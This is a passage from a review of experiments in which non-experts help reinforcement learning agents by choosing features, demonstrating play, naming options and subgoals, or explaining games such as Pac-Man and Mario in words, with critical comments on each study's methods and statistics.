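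Their 48 "non-experts" were computer science students specialising in AI, not lay people. They could program but had little or no practical experience of reinforcement learning. Each had 45 minutes to write a function that turned the full state into a simpler one.

Sixteen students worked on a two-player soccer game on an 8-by-8 grid. Only three of their abstractions did better than plain Q-learning during training, and none did afterwards. On average, the agents with abstractions won 43% of their games during training, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning. Another 16 students worked on Pursuit, in which two predators chase their prey around a larger grid. Four of these abstractions beat plain Q-learning during training, and eight did at least as well as it afterwards. The last 16 students worked on a version of Super Mario, and ten of their abstractions brought no improvement during or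 after training.

The same students were more successful with other kinds of help. In Pursuit, 15 of the 16 sped up learning by adding rewards, nearly always for moving towards the prey. With the researchers' own method, in which students declared some state-action pairs to be similar without merging them, 12 of the 16 sped up learning in soccer and 14 of the 16 in Pursuit. In Mario, however, this method failed even more often than abstraction.

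The taxi example shows how this differs from a state abstraction. When the agent learned that Putdown on Red earns 19 points, that entry in its table rose from 0 to 9.5. If the designer has given another state-action pair a similarity of 0.5 to this one, its entry rises by half as much, to 4.75. The agent still has two entries, and later experience can change each one separately. If the designer had merged the states, they would share one entry, and the agent could never learn that they differ.

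This does not show that people can't choose features. The soccer state contained only the positions of the two players and who had the ball, so there was nothing obvious to leave out. The students had to invent a coarser description, which is harder than selecting features from a list. Mario had 27 state features and more room for simplification, but Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the time limit was too tight, especially as each test run took up to half a minute.

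Still, these students knew far more about the algorithm than a lay person would, and many of them made it worse. Their opinions also poorly predicted which methods worked. When asked how well each method suited the Pursuit task, they rated abstraction 7.3 out of 10, extra rewards 7.1 and the similarity method 5.7.

### Inferring the features from play

People who can't list the features they use may still reveal them by playing. Cobo and colleagues chose this route with Abstraction from Demonstration (AfD) because asking people directly requires an interface for presenting the features, and people who understand what each feature means and what follows from choosing it. AfD works in three steps:

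1. People play the game while a program records each state and the action they took in it.
2. A feature selector looks for a small set of features that is enough to predict the players' actions.
3. The agent discards all other features and learns the game from reward, by trial and error.

AfD uses the demonstrations only to choose features, so the agent never copies a move. In the third step, each game starts with a random state and action. The agent uses Monte Carlo learning because Q-learning can fail when merged states differ in value.

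Cobo and colleagues tried two feature selectors. One of them, C4.5-greedy, uses a program that builds decision trees to predict the players' actions. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one that matters least for accuracy, measured as the improvement over always guessing the most common action. It stops when the next removal would reduce accuracy by more than 2% of its current value or more than 10% of its original value. For example, if players move up 60% of the time and the tree predicts 80% of their actions, its accuracy is 20 percentage points. If removing a feature would mean that the tree predicted only 79% of actions, accuracy would fall by 5%, to 19 points, so the selector would keep the feature and stop. The exact thresholds made little difference in tests.

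The other selector, Cfs+voting, processes each person's play separately, selecting features that each predict the action well but overlap little with each other. It then keeps the features selected for at least half of the people, so one player's odd habits have little influence.

Cobo and colleagues argue that, with unlimited demonstrations, AfD can do no worse than direct imitation, in which a classifier learns to copy the players' actions using all the features. The selector can then measure exactly how much each feature contributes to the prediction, so it never drops a feature whose removal would make the predictions worse. The remaining features can therefore represent a policy that predicts the players' actions as well as the imitator does. The agent uses the reward to look for the best policy it can represent, which should be at least as good as the imitator's.

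The argument has gaps. Two policies can match the same percentage of a player's moves and still earn different rewards, because a wrong move in front of a car loses more reward than one on an empty road. The argument also assumes that Monte Carlo learning finds the best policy on merged states, which is not certain. Finally, the selectors don't quite do what the argument requires. C4.5-greedy accepts small losses of accuracy, and Cfs+voting scores features by correlation without testing the predictive accuracy of the final set.

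Cobo and colleagues first tested abstraction from demonstration (AfD) on the game of Pong. The agent had five features: the height of its paddle, the height of the opponent's paddle, and the ball's two coordinates and angle. From 23 recorded games, AfD found that the opponent's position had not influenced the human teacher's moves. Dropping it reduced the number of possible states from about 6 million to about 250,000. The agent then reached the maximum score of 60 after 59 games, while a standard learner with all five features needed 2,554. The teacher averaged 56.5, and direct imitation of the teacher averaged 15.7.

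For Frogger, the researchers recruited 14 non-expert players, six men and eight women, who had three minutes to practice and then played for ten. The players got the frog across between 31% and 55% of the time. The researchers kept only successful games and removed pauses, which left 464 games and 17,221 recorded moves. They also tested AfD with the best player's 24 games alone.

| Success rate in Frogger | With all 14 people's games | With the best player's games |
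|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 31–55% | 55% |
| Direct imitation | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| AfD with C4.5-greedy | 97.4% | 88.3% |
| AfD with Cfs+voting | 97.0% | Not tested |

An agent that used all 306 features succeeded less than 0.2% of the time, even after nearly 1.7 million steps. It rarely saw the same state twice, so by then it had filled 19 gigabytes of memory. AfD outperformed this agent within 1,000 steps.

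AfD kept only 9 to 12 of the 306 features. When it used all the players' games, these included the five cells that Cobo and colleagues considered essential: the cells to the left and right of the frog, and the three nearest cells in the row ahead. When it used only the best player's games, it missed one of the five, which the researchers think explains the lower score. Most of the other features it kept were also useful, such as for lining the frog up with a goal while it was in a safe row.

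AfD did much better than imitation with the same recordings, partly because several moves are often equally good but a player can make only one of them, so a classifier learns to treat the others as wrong. An imitator's mistakes also lead it into situations that the players never faced, where it has no examples to copy. AfD uses the recordings only to find which features help to predict the players' moves, and it learns how to act from the reward. People who failed about half the time or more could therefore help to produce an agent that almost always succeeded.

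The comparison with the 306-feature agent is less impressive, because few designers would give a plain table that many features. A designer who assumed only that near things matter more than far ones might have kept the eight cells around the frog, which include all five essential ones. The experiment didn't compare the players' features with a simple rule like this, so it's unclear how much their games added to what a designer could have guessed.

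It also provides little evidence about how much people differ. The main result comes from the pooled games of 14 people, and the researchers separately tested only the best player's games. A typical player, or one who succeeded 31% of the time, might have led AfD to worse features. Having 17,221 moves doesn't help answer this question, just as having 100 classifiers didn't in the grocery experiment.

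Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz, from the same group, later extended the approach in *Automatic Task Decomposition and State Abstraction from Demonstration*, which also divides the task into subtasks that can each need different features. The original AfD paper gives the example of a robot that plays the piano. To play a single note, the robot needs the position of its fingers relative to the keys, but to choose the next note, it needs only the number of notes it has already played. Cobo, Subramanian and colleagues (2014), in *Abstraction from demonstration for efficient reinforcement learning in high-dimensional domains*, then presented AfD as the first of a family of algorithms.

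### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

AfD can't find a feature that the designer didn't provide. A checklist can't offer one either, as crowd workers discovered when they wanted a feature for handles. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents a way for people to teach a robot a new feature. The methods above use features in a state abstraction that speeds up learning, but here the new feature becomes part of the robot's reward function, which represents what the person wants. The robot then plans its movements with an optimisation program instead of learning them by trial and error.

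In the main example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot rates positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the distance from the table and the angle of the cup. It normally responds to a push by adjusting the weights. If no set of weights explains the push well, the robot treats this as a sign that a feature is missing and asks the person for feature traces.

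To give a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is absent. In this case, the arm starts directly above the laptop and moves away until the person is comfortable with the distance. The person usually doesn't have to give any numbers, because the order of the positions provides the information. Each position should have a higher value of the feature than every later position. A trace of 39 positions, the average in one of the experiments, therefore gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give more than 7,000.

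A neural network learns a function φ that assigns each position s a value between 0 and 1. The training assumes that a person will place position s before position s′ with probability

e^φ(s) / [ e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′) ]

and adjusts the network to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. If φ is 1 for one position and 0 for the other, the probability is 0.73, so the method allows for some positions in the wrong order. The training also treats the starting points of all traces as equal to each other, and does the same for the end points, to make different traces comparable. When the network is ready, the robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and goes back to the original push. The further the push took the arm from the laptop, the more the robot raises the penalty for being near it.

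Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who were unfamiliar with the method. Because of the pandemic, the participants used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. They watched an instruction video, practiced on one feature and saw how well the robot had learned it. Then they taught three more features with ten traces each: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and a rule for keeping away from a person, especially from the area in front of them. The researchers measured how far the learned values were from the correct ones at 10,000 positions. The participants' features were much closer to the correct ones than those of untrained networks, and not significantly worse than features taught by the researchers.

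As Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good. The comparison also again counts cases that don't each come from a different person. For each feature, the researchers gave 20 traces and drew 12 sets of ten from them to make the 12 "expert" cases. Two random sets drawn this way share five traces on average. The published statistics are consistent with 108 cases, made up of 12 participants, 12 expert sets and 12 untrained networks for each of three features. Apart from the researchers, the only independent teachers were the 12 participants.

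These participants were not typical lay people either. Eleven of the 12 were men, all were between 18 and 30, and all had a technical background. They also taught features that the researchers had chosen. In real use, a person would first have to work out what bothered them about the robot's behavior. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

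The participants' features were still useful. When the robot used them to learn a complete reward function, it came closer to the correct one than a method that learned everything from demonstrations of the whole task, even though experts gave those demonstrations on a real robot. But experts also supplied the corrections that taught the robot how to weigh the participants' features.

The designers also still chose the 27 measurements that the network received, and had to train it on either positions or orientations because it picked up accidental correlations when it had both. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) had people teach every feature from scratch, so the robot had no designer-made features. Their method still usually did better than learning from demonstrations, but the results were less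 clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

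## Experiments in which lay people name and teach high-level actions

People readily divide an activity into parts and tend to agree on where the parts begin and end. Subramanian and colleagues cite psychological research that found such agreement among adults who watched someone cleaning a kitchen. Each part could become an option. In 2011, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether volunteers would propose useful options for two games and could teach those options to an agent.

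### Ten volunteers and their buttons

The ten volunteers came from the Georgia Tech campus community. The researchers didn't report whether any of them had studied machine learning. Each volunteer played either Taxi or Pac-Man. In Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze to eat dots while two ghosts chase it. After eating one of two power pellets, the character can eat the ghosts for a short time.

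The volunteers first played using buttons for the primitive actions until they knew the controls. The researchers then asked them to suggest new buttons that would make winning "easier and faster", up to three for Taxi and four for Pac-Man.

In Taxi, 60% of participants proposed a button for "go to passenger and pickup", and 60% proposed one for "go to destination and dropoff". Forty percent proposed each of the separate buttons for going to the passenger, going to the destination, and picking up or dropping off, and 20% wanted a button for moving away from obstacles. In Pac-Man, all participants wanted buttons for going to the closest food, avoiding a ghost and going to the nearest power pellet, and 40% wanted one for eating a ghost. These percentages suggest that each game had five participants, so 60% is probably three people.

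The buttons are more general than a fixed series of moves, because "go to passenger" works wherever the passenger is. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that people break problems down in a way that fits the options framework. The question encouraged such answers, though, since anyone who can add only three buttons to speed up a game will probably make each one replace several key presses. The agreement between players is more informative. All the Pac-Man players chose the same three buttons, so another small group would probably produce a similar list.

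### Teaching an option by playing

Six of the volunteers then taught options for one of the games. The researchers chose the buttons that most of the other four volunteers had proposed, so the six didn't necessarily teach their own ideas. The chosen buttons were the two combined ones in Taxi and those for food, ghosts and power pellets in Pac-Man.

For each option, the volunteers first answered a yes/no question about every feature, such as whether "go to passenger and pickup" depends on the destination. They could therefore rule out the destination for this option and keep it for "go to destination and dropoff", which a single checklist for all options would not allow. They then used the primitive actions to demonstrate the option from random starting states, with only the chosen features active.

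A learning program turned the demonstrations into three decision trees, which make predictions by asking a series of questions about the features:

- The policy tree predicts which action the person would take in a given state.
- The initiation tree predicts whether the option can start there. It treats the states that the person visited as examples of where it can.
- The termination tree predicts whether the option ends there, based on the last state of each demonstration.

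The program then tested whether it needed more demonstrations. It ran the learned policy and compared its average reward with the person's. For the other two trees it used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a tree on nine tenths of the examples, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every example has been used for testing. If the policy earned too little or either tree made too many errors, the person had to demonstrate the option from more starting states.

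Accuracy reached an acceptable level with a little over 40 demonstrations. People took on average no more than 15 minutes to give the maximum number of demonstrations in Taxi, and no more than 20 minutes in Pac-Man.

An option can pass these tests without being good. The policy only has to match the person's own reward, so it can pass with a low reward if the person played poorly. Cross-validation can't reveal errors in parts of the game that the person never visited. Subramanian and colleagues didn't test the method without the feature questions, so it's unclear how much the answers helped.

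### Faster planning, lower reward

The researchers compared the human options with primitive actions and with options from an algorithm. The algorithm finds bottlenecks, the states an agent visits most often across a set of related tasks, and builds an option for reaching each one. For the main comparison, a program calculated the best policy by value iteration, which keeps updating the value of every state until the values settle. The times therefore measure computation, not how many games an agent has to play.

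| | Computation time (seconds) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, primitive actions | 17.45 | −2.294 |
| Taxi, human options | 10.45 | −4.294 |
| Taxi, automatic options | 25.75 | −4.311 |
| Pac-Man, primitive actions | 600 | 1,890 |
| Pac-Man, human options | 60.45 | 1,790 |
| Pac-Man, automatic options | 120.47 | 1,442 |

Human options reduced computation time by 40% in Taxi and 90% in Pac-Man, but in both games they led to a lower final reward than primitive actions. The loss in Pac-Man was only about 5%, which many designers would accept for a tenfold increase in speed.

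The comparison with automatic options is less clear than Subramanian and colleagues suggest. They describe human options as better in both reward and time, but in Taxi the rewards were almost identical. They also write that automatic options were faster than primitive actions, which was true in Pac-Man but not in Taxi, where they took nearly 50% longer. The algorithm produced nine options for Taxi: a pickup and a dropoff option for each of the four named squares, and one for reaching the center of the grid. The volunteers' two options covered the same tasks as the eight pickup and dropoff options. With the automatic options, the program therefore had more choices to consider than with the six primitive actions.

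Subramanian and colleagues attribute the lower reward to imperfect models of the options. In Pac-Man, the set of options was also incomplete. Only 40% of the players had asked for a button to eat ghosts, so the agent had no option for eating them after it ate a power pellet. The researchers think people may have cared more about survival than about points. Keeping the primitive actions alongside the options would have protected against the loss of reward.

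In a separate test in Taxi, an agent that learned by trial and error with Q-learning also improved faster with human options than with automatic ones.

### Options that have to stop early

"Avoid ghost" has no natural end, because a ghost that is far away now may return in a few seconds. "Go to passenger and pickup", by contrast, is complete when the passenger is in the taxi. If the "Avoid ghost" option runs until the ghosts are gone, Pac-Man may never eat, and if it stops as soon as the nearest ghost is a few steps away, Pac-Man may turn back towards the ghost.

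"Go to the closest food" has a clear end, but the agent has to drop the option at once if a ghost enters the corridor. Subramanian and colleagues found that these options rarely ran to completion in Pac-Man. The players may have expected to press and release the buttons as the situation changed, whereas an option in its basic form runs until its own termination condition is met.

Letting the agent abandon an option early solves part of the problem. But there are many ways to decide when it should, and Subramanian and colleagues doubted that any one is best for every task. They suggested treating options as modules that all run at once and compete for control. "Avoid ghost" would then be active throughout the game but take over only when a ghost was close. They left testing this idea to future research.

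### Finding the parts of a task in recorded play

A designer can also look for the parts of a task in how people play, without asking them to name anything. Abstraction from Demonstration, described in the previous section, looks for one small set of features that predicts a player's actions throughout the task. Cobo and colleagues later developed Automatic Decomposition and Abstraction (ADA) for tasks in which every feature matters at some point but only a few matter at any one time. In their example, a driver pays attention to the car keys only at the start and end of a trip.

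ADA defines a subtask as a region of the state space in which a particular subset of features is enough to choose good actions. To find these regions, it measures the mutual information between each feature F and the player's action A, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(F; A) = Σ p(f, a) log [ p(f, a) / ( p(f) p(a) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of feature value f and action a, and p is how often each occurs in the recordings. If the feature and the action are unrelated, p(f, a) equals p(f) p(a), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. If a feature with two equally common values always determines which of two actions the player takes, the result is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2).

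ADA considers many possible boundaries for splitting the states into two regions. For each boundary, it computes a vector of every feature's mutual information on each side, scales both vectors to length 1, and measures the distance between them. It chooses the boundary with the greatest distance and repeats the process within each region until no useful boundary remains.

Taxi shows why this works. Suppose that while the passenger is waiting, their location has 0.5 bits of mutual information with the driver's action and the destination has none. Once the passenger is aboard, the destination has 0.5 bits and the passenger's location has none, because it is always "in the taxi". After scaling, the lists for the two stages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance between them is √2, the largest possible. A boundary between the north and south of the grid would probably score much lower, because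 each feature matters about as much in one half as in the other. The best boundary is therefore the pickup, which is also where the volunteers divided the task into two buttons. Cobo and colleagues mention Taxi as a suitable task but didn't run ADA on it.

They tested it on two games in which a panda collects colored balls on a sphere. In one game the order of the colors is fixed, and in the other the panda's own color shows which balls it can pick up. The researchers recorded 400 rounds of the first game, about two hours of play. For the second, they recorded 200 rounds from one person and 300 from another. They didn't say how much these players knew about machine learning.

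With all the recordings, ADA split both games by the color of the next ball and found that only the angle to that ball mattered. The policy it then built from the recorded moves completed every round. In the fixed-order game, the policy took 336 steps on average, compared with 311 for people. After it improved further through trial and error, it averaged 267. Direct imitation with a decision tree completed less than 3% of rounds. Abstraction from Demonstration, which had to use the same features for the whole game, did no better than moving at random.

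ADA needs enough gameplay data to estimate mutual information reliably, and it found no subtasks when given only 100 rounds from one player. The designer also has to specify which kinds of boundaries to consider. Because ADA evaluates one feature at a time, it misses cases in which two features matter only in combination, such as when the right action depends on whether they have the same value.

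ADA doesn't require people to answer questions about features, but it took hours of recordings, whereas the volunteers taught their options in 20 minutes or less. It also can divide a task only where the relevant features change, and it doesn't name the parts, so a person can't easily refer to them later.

In *Learning Options from Demonstrations*, Tamassia, Zambetta and colleagues compared the two approaches in Pac-Man. Their algorithm goes through a recorded game backwards. It treats the final state as the player's goal and calculates the best move towards it from each earlier state. When the player's move differs, the algorithm takes the state after that move as a new goal and continues from there. The four most common types of goal become options. For comparison, the researchers programmed four options based on the volunteers' suggestions from 2011: go to the closest food, capsule (power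 pellet) or ghost, and avoid the closest ghost. Each option had a 20% chance of ending at every step, so it ran for about five steps on average before the agent could choose again.

All agents kept their primitive actions and played 3,000 games in each of 200 runs. The agent with the volunteers' options scored higher during learning, but the agents with options from recorded play scored higher afterwards, mainly because they ate more ghosts. The volunteers' suggestions may therefore be most useful when early mistakes have serious consequences. However, the recordings came from two programs and two of the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show that recordings of lay people's games would work as well.

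### Good players, poor players and rules worth breaking

In *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints*, Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues (2015) turned Pac-Man players' "should do" actions into options and their "don't do" actions into constraints. The constraints prevent the agent from taking certain primitive actions in certain states.

The players' knowledge came from an earlier study, *Option and constraint generation using Work Domain Analysis* (Tokadli and Feigh, 2014). Tokadli and Feigh mapped how each of several people familiar with Pac-Man understood its goals and the means of achieving them. They then combined the best players' maps into one and the worst players' maps into another. The worst players described only defensive strategies, while the best also described ways to attack. The best players also had more goals, adapted more to the situation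 and gave more sophisticated constraints.

Rosalia and colleagues trained one agent with the good players' options and constraints and another with the poor players', for 10,000 games in each of 200 runs. On the original-sized board, the agent with the good players' help scored significantly higher than the one with the poor players' help, which did significantly better than an agent with only primitive actions. Another agent used options and constraints defined by machine-learning researchers, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the agent with the good players' help.

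This suggests that skill at the game mattered more than training in machine learning. But the experiment compared only one combined set of advice from each group, so the 200 runs don't measure how much individual players differ. The researchers themselves converted the players' knowledge into options and constraints, so even the "non-expert" agents depended on experts.

Skill may matter less when people demonstrate than when they set constraints. Tamassia and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how well their demonstrators played and how well the agents learned, though four demonstrators are too few to settle the question. A difference is plausible because an agent that takes only goals from a recording can still learn better ways to reach them, but it can't discover that a constraint is wrong if it always has to obey it.

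The good players' constraints included avoiding ghosts and not leaving a quadrant of the maze until all the food there was gone. The agent did much better when it obeyed the ghost rule but could break the quadrant rule. The players hadn't always followed their own rules either.

More surprisingly, an agent that could sometimes break the quadrant rule did significantly better than one that had never received it. The probability that the agent could take a forbidden action rose from 20% at the start of training to 100% at the end, so the rule shaped early exploration and then faded, much like the temporary advice described earlier. The agent may have learned from the rule to clear an area systematically before it learned when to leave. The estimated gain ranged from 5 to 277 points, so its size is very uncertain. Breaking the wrong rule led to very poor scores.

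A designer therefore needs to know which rule the agent should be free to break. Rosalia and colleagues propose an algorithm for two rules, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a group of agents with only rule A, a group with only rule B and a group with both, starting with a small number of games.
2. Use t-tests to compare the average score of each single-rule group with that of the group with both rules.
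3. If either difference is not significant, add a game and repeat. If there is still no clear result at a preset maximum, allow the agent to break both rules.
4. If agents with only rule A do better than agents with both, rule B is doing harm, so allow the agent to break it. Do the same for rule A if agents with only rule B do better.

The last step of the published pseudocode appears to contain a mistake. It uses the same comparison for both rules, so it would always classify both as rules to break or both as rules to obey. The version above follows the researchers' reasoning about Pac-Man, where agents with only the ghost rule did better than agents with both rules after a single game.

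Repeating the test until it gives a significant result also increases the risk of a false alarm. The method needs a safe place to experiment because one group has to play without the rule about ghosts. Experimenting safely is easy in a video game but might not be on a road. A designer could also ask the players when they make exceptions.

### Subgoals for deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with a neural network, so an agent can learn from images or continuous measurements. Tasks with such inputs are often too difficult for a person to demonstrate well. But a person may still recognize a subgoal, a state the agent should reach on the way to its final goal, and let the agent learn how to get there.

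Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, built an early system for teaching an agent high-level actions. The user watches videos of the agent's attempts and labels about 400 frames according to whether they show a desired state, such as a spacecraft that is level and nearly still. A neural network learns to recognize this state, and its output becomes the reward for training a behavior that reaches that state. The user then controls the agent with these behaviors instead of the original actions. Each behavior runs for a fixed, short time before the user chooses again, which avoids having to decide when to interrupt it.

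The researchers tried this on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. They defined four behaviors in about an hour: stabilizing the descent, flying left, flying right and dropping with the engines off. Using these behaviors, they needed only eight demonstrations, or about 15 minutes of work, to train an agent that landed successfully more than 90% of the time. A method that learned from people's comparisons of video clips, also with 15 minutes of human time, succeeded in only one of three runs. This comparison leaves out the hour spent defining the behaviors. The interface was meant for non-technical users, but the researchers seem to have been the only users in this case study.

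Okudo and Yamada tested subgoals from other people in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Ten participants, half of them computer science graduate students, each marked two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms and two on a pinball table with obstacles. Another five, all amateurs in computer science, described in writing how a robot arm should pick up an object and move it. They were asked to teach the robot as they would teach their child.

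The agent received extra reward for reaching the subgoals in order. Okudo and Yamada calculated this reward with the potential-based method described earlier, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential was η times the number of subgoals reached so far. For example, with η = 1 and γ = 0.99, reaching the first subgoal adds 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 to the reward, and each later step before the second subgoal subtracts 0.01. A simpler version gave a potential only to the subgoal states, so the agent gained 0.99 on arrival and lost 1 when it left. In the four rooms, the agent did much worse with this version than with no help.

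The table shows how long the agents took on average to reach a given level of performance.

| Task and target | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, goal within 50 steps | 35.9 episodes | 37.7 episodes | 53.9 episodes |
| Pinball, goal within 1,000 steps | 63.7 episodes | 72.4 episodes | 101 episodes |
| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 epochs | 175 epochs | 110 epochs |

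In the four rooms and in pinball, people's subgoals were not significantly better than random ones. Okudo and Yamada think this is because many random positions were useful. About 65% of the random subgoals in the four rooms and about 20% of those in pinball lay on an optimal path. In the robot arm task, none of them did, and people's subgoals were significantly better than random ones at the 60% target. All five participants had given the same two subgoals for the arm, which were to move to where it can grasp the object and then to grasp it. Even in this task, the advantage over an agent without subgoals was not statistically significant.

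People may also find it easier to judge progress than to choose subgoals. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) showed people two states the agent had reached and asked which was closer to the goal. A neural network learned from the answers to estimate how far any state is from the goal. The agent usually returned to a state the network rated as close and explored at random from there.

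The answers affected only where the agent explored. It learned how to act from its own attempts, because even an attempt that ends in the wrong place is a correct example of how to get there. Mistaken answers could therefore waste time, but the agent would not copy them into its policy. In simulations, the agent still learned the task when the researchers added a lot of noise to the answers, but it took longer.

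For their largest experiment with people, the researchers recruited 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries from among their collaborators' acquaintances. The volunteers, who took about two minutes each on average, gave 2,678 answers to help a simulated robot arm open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The agent learned better with their answers than with a program's answers or with 1,670 answers from four people. Because the larger group gave more answers, the second comparison doesn't show that a more varied group is better.

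The volunteers also didn't have to break down the task themselves, because the instructions listed the three steps and included a video of a successful attempt. The experiment therefore shows that lay people can recognize progress through steps that someone else has chosen. Torne and colleagues also compared their method with one in which a person directly selects the state to explore from. Direct selection needed about twice as many inputs, but in this test a program gave the answers instead of a person.

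More recent work raises the question of whether people need to supply subgoals at all. In *DISCOVER* (2025), an agent that selected its own intermediate goals solved tasks that exploration methods without such goals could not. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) compares automatic subgoals with subgoals that the researchers placed at the doorways between rooms, as many people would. With the doorway subgoals, the agent took about twice as long to learn, and its final path was about ten steps longer. The researchers suggest that the fixed subgoals restricted exploration.

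Language models can also produce the kind of list that Subramanian and colleagues got from volunteers. *RDA* (2026) prompts a model to divide a simple task into about five subtasks and a long one into about ten. The model receives an image of the environment and its code, including the exact condition for success, which a lay adviser would not normally have. *SGR-OPSD* (2026) uses written subgoal plans to guide an agent's training on simulated household tasks. The plans specify the objects, destinations and order of steps before the agent begins, and are much shorter than the general instructions used for comparison.

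People still divide tasks spontaneously when it helps them. In *InterPReT* (2026), lay people taught a simulated car to drive around a track by demonstrating, and the final analysis included 34 of them. Some could not reliably finish a lap, so they demonstrated different sections of the track separately. The car learned by imitation, not from reward, but demonstrating sections separately could also help people teach options for tasks they can't complete in one go.

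People may also have subgoals that they don't think to mention and that a program can't infer from the stated goal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) presents a planner that identifies possible hidden subgoals and asks the user about them in as few questions as possible. The researchers have tested it on standard planning problems but not yet with users.

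## Experiments in which lay people explain a task in their own words

For most people, the easiest way to teach a task is to talk about it, rather than tick boxes, demonstrate anything or mark subgoals on a map. But a program then has to turn ordinary sentences into something a reinforcement learner can use.

In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain the video game Mario Bros. The player steers Mario to the right through a level, collecting coins and avoiding enemies and chasms. The primitive actions are right, left, jump and speed, and Mario can perform several at once.

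The participants first played at three levels of difficulty until they were comfortable with the game. Then they explained it three times:

1. In the free explanation, a researcher said "Imagine I know nothing about how to play Mario" and let them talk.
2. In the prompted explanation, the researcher asked for one action for each object, in the form "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action." The participants still answered aloud, from memory and in their own words.
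3. On a fill-in form, they saw a list of actions and a list of objects with pictures, and chose one action for each object they considered important.

The free explanation came first so that the researchers' vocabulary could not influence it.

### What people said and left out

None of the five gave a number for any distance, position or speed. They talked about objects, and often about groups of objects, such as "enemies", "obstacles" and "things coming at you". This is a problem for systems that expect rules with exact conditions, because a person will say "jump on the enemy" but not how many blocks away the enemy should be or how long to hold down the key.

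People also named actions that the agent didn't have. "Get the coin" can mean going left, going right or jumping, depending on where the coin is, so it is closer to an option than to a primitive action. Some people described sequences, such as speeding up and then jumping over a chasm.

Much of what participants said was not directly useful to the agent. Several described what things look like ("You are a guy in red clothes"), and many gave reasons for their advice, as if they had to convince the agent. Many also drew on other games, most often by advising the agent to use tunnels to reach secret levels, which this version of the game didn't have.

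The amount of detail depended on experience with video games. The participant who had played the fewest gave the most detail and often added which key to press. Once, this participant described the right action but named the wrong key. The participant who had played the most gave the least detail and assumed that the agent already knew what its actions did.

People tended to leave out whatever seemed too easy to mention. Almost nobody explained what to do about steps. More seriously, nobody gave advice about chasms in the free explanations, although chasms were the leading cause of death in the game. Three of the five people gave some when prompted, and all five did on the form.

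The prompt increased the number of sentences that linked an object to an action from 19 to 27, but it made the advice worse. Nearly every answer was "jump", and Mario will eventually lose the level if he only jumps straight up. Answers became varied again when people used the form. Krening and colleagues attribute the worse advice to the mental load of the prompt, because people had to remember the objects and fit their answers to a pattern while speaking. People using the form did not have to do either.

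This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure mental load. "Jump" may also have been a sensible short answer to a request for one action, since a human listener would assume that Mario keeps moving to the right. The form offered combined actions such as jumping right at speed, so people could specify the direction without thinking to mention it.

Five people are too few to show what lay explanations are usually like. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), eighty people each played ten simple video games and wrote a message about each one for the next player, who could edit it and pass it on. A language model classified the resulting 3,994 sentences and was about 79% accurate on those that people had also labelled.

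Most of the sentences described how the game works or what the player should do, in roughly equal numbers. A rule such as "yellow squares can be reverted" describes the game without recommending an action, so a system that only stores actions for objects would have to discard it. Players did better when the message they received contained more of either kind of sentence, which suggests that discarding such rules would lose useful information. People also mentioned ways to lose more often than ways to win. The messages tended to grow from two sentences to six over eight generations of players, so one person's first explanation probably contains much less than a group could provide. However, the readers were people, who can fill in what a message leaves out.

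### Separating advice from warnings

"Jump on enemies" and "Don't walk into enemies" both link an object to an action, but the agent should do the first and avoid the second. To tell such instructions apart without restricting people's vocabulary, Krening and colleagues used sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. Companies use it to find out whether customers like a product, but Krening notes that researchers had rarely applied it to choosing actions.

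The researchers rated each sentence with a Stanford neural network trained on movie reviews. They treated sentences rated positive or neutral as advice and those rated negative as warnings.

| | Free explanations | Prompted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as advice that were advice | 86% | 95% |
| Sentences labelled as warnings that were warnings | 47% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 50% |
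| Overall accuracy after splitting sentences | 83% | 86% |

The figures for the free explanations are not quite consistent. The network labelled about half of the sentences as advice, so 86% and 47% should give an overall accuracy of about two thirds, not 56%. Either way, its labels for warnings were unreliable.

One cause of the errors was that people gave reasons for their advice. "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life" is advice, but its second half describes a bad outcome. The game's vocabulary also caused errors, because words like "enemy", "shooting" and "hole" are negative in ordinary English. The network labelled "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as a warning, although it is advice.

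Krening and colleagues therefore split every sentence with a negative label into clauses and rated each clause. If at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral, they relabelled the sentence as advice. In the example, "There are holes in the ground" is negative and "you should jump over" is neutral, so the sentence becomes advice. This raised accuracy to around 85% for both kinds of explanation.

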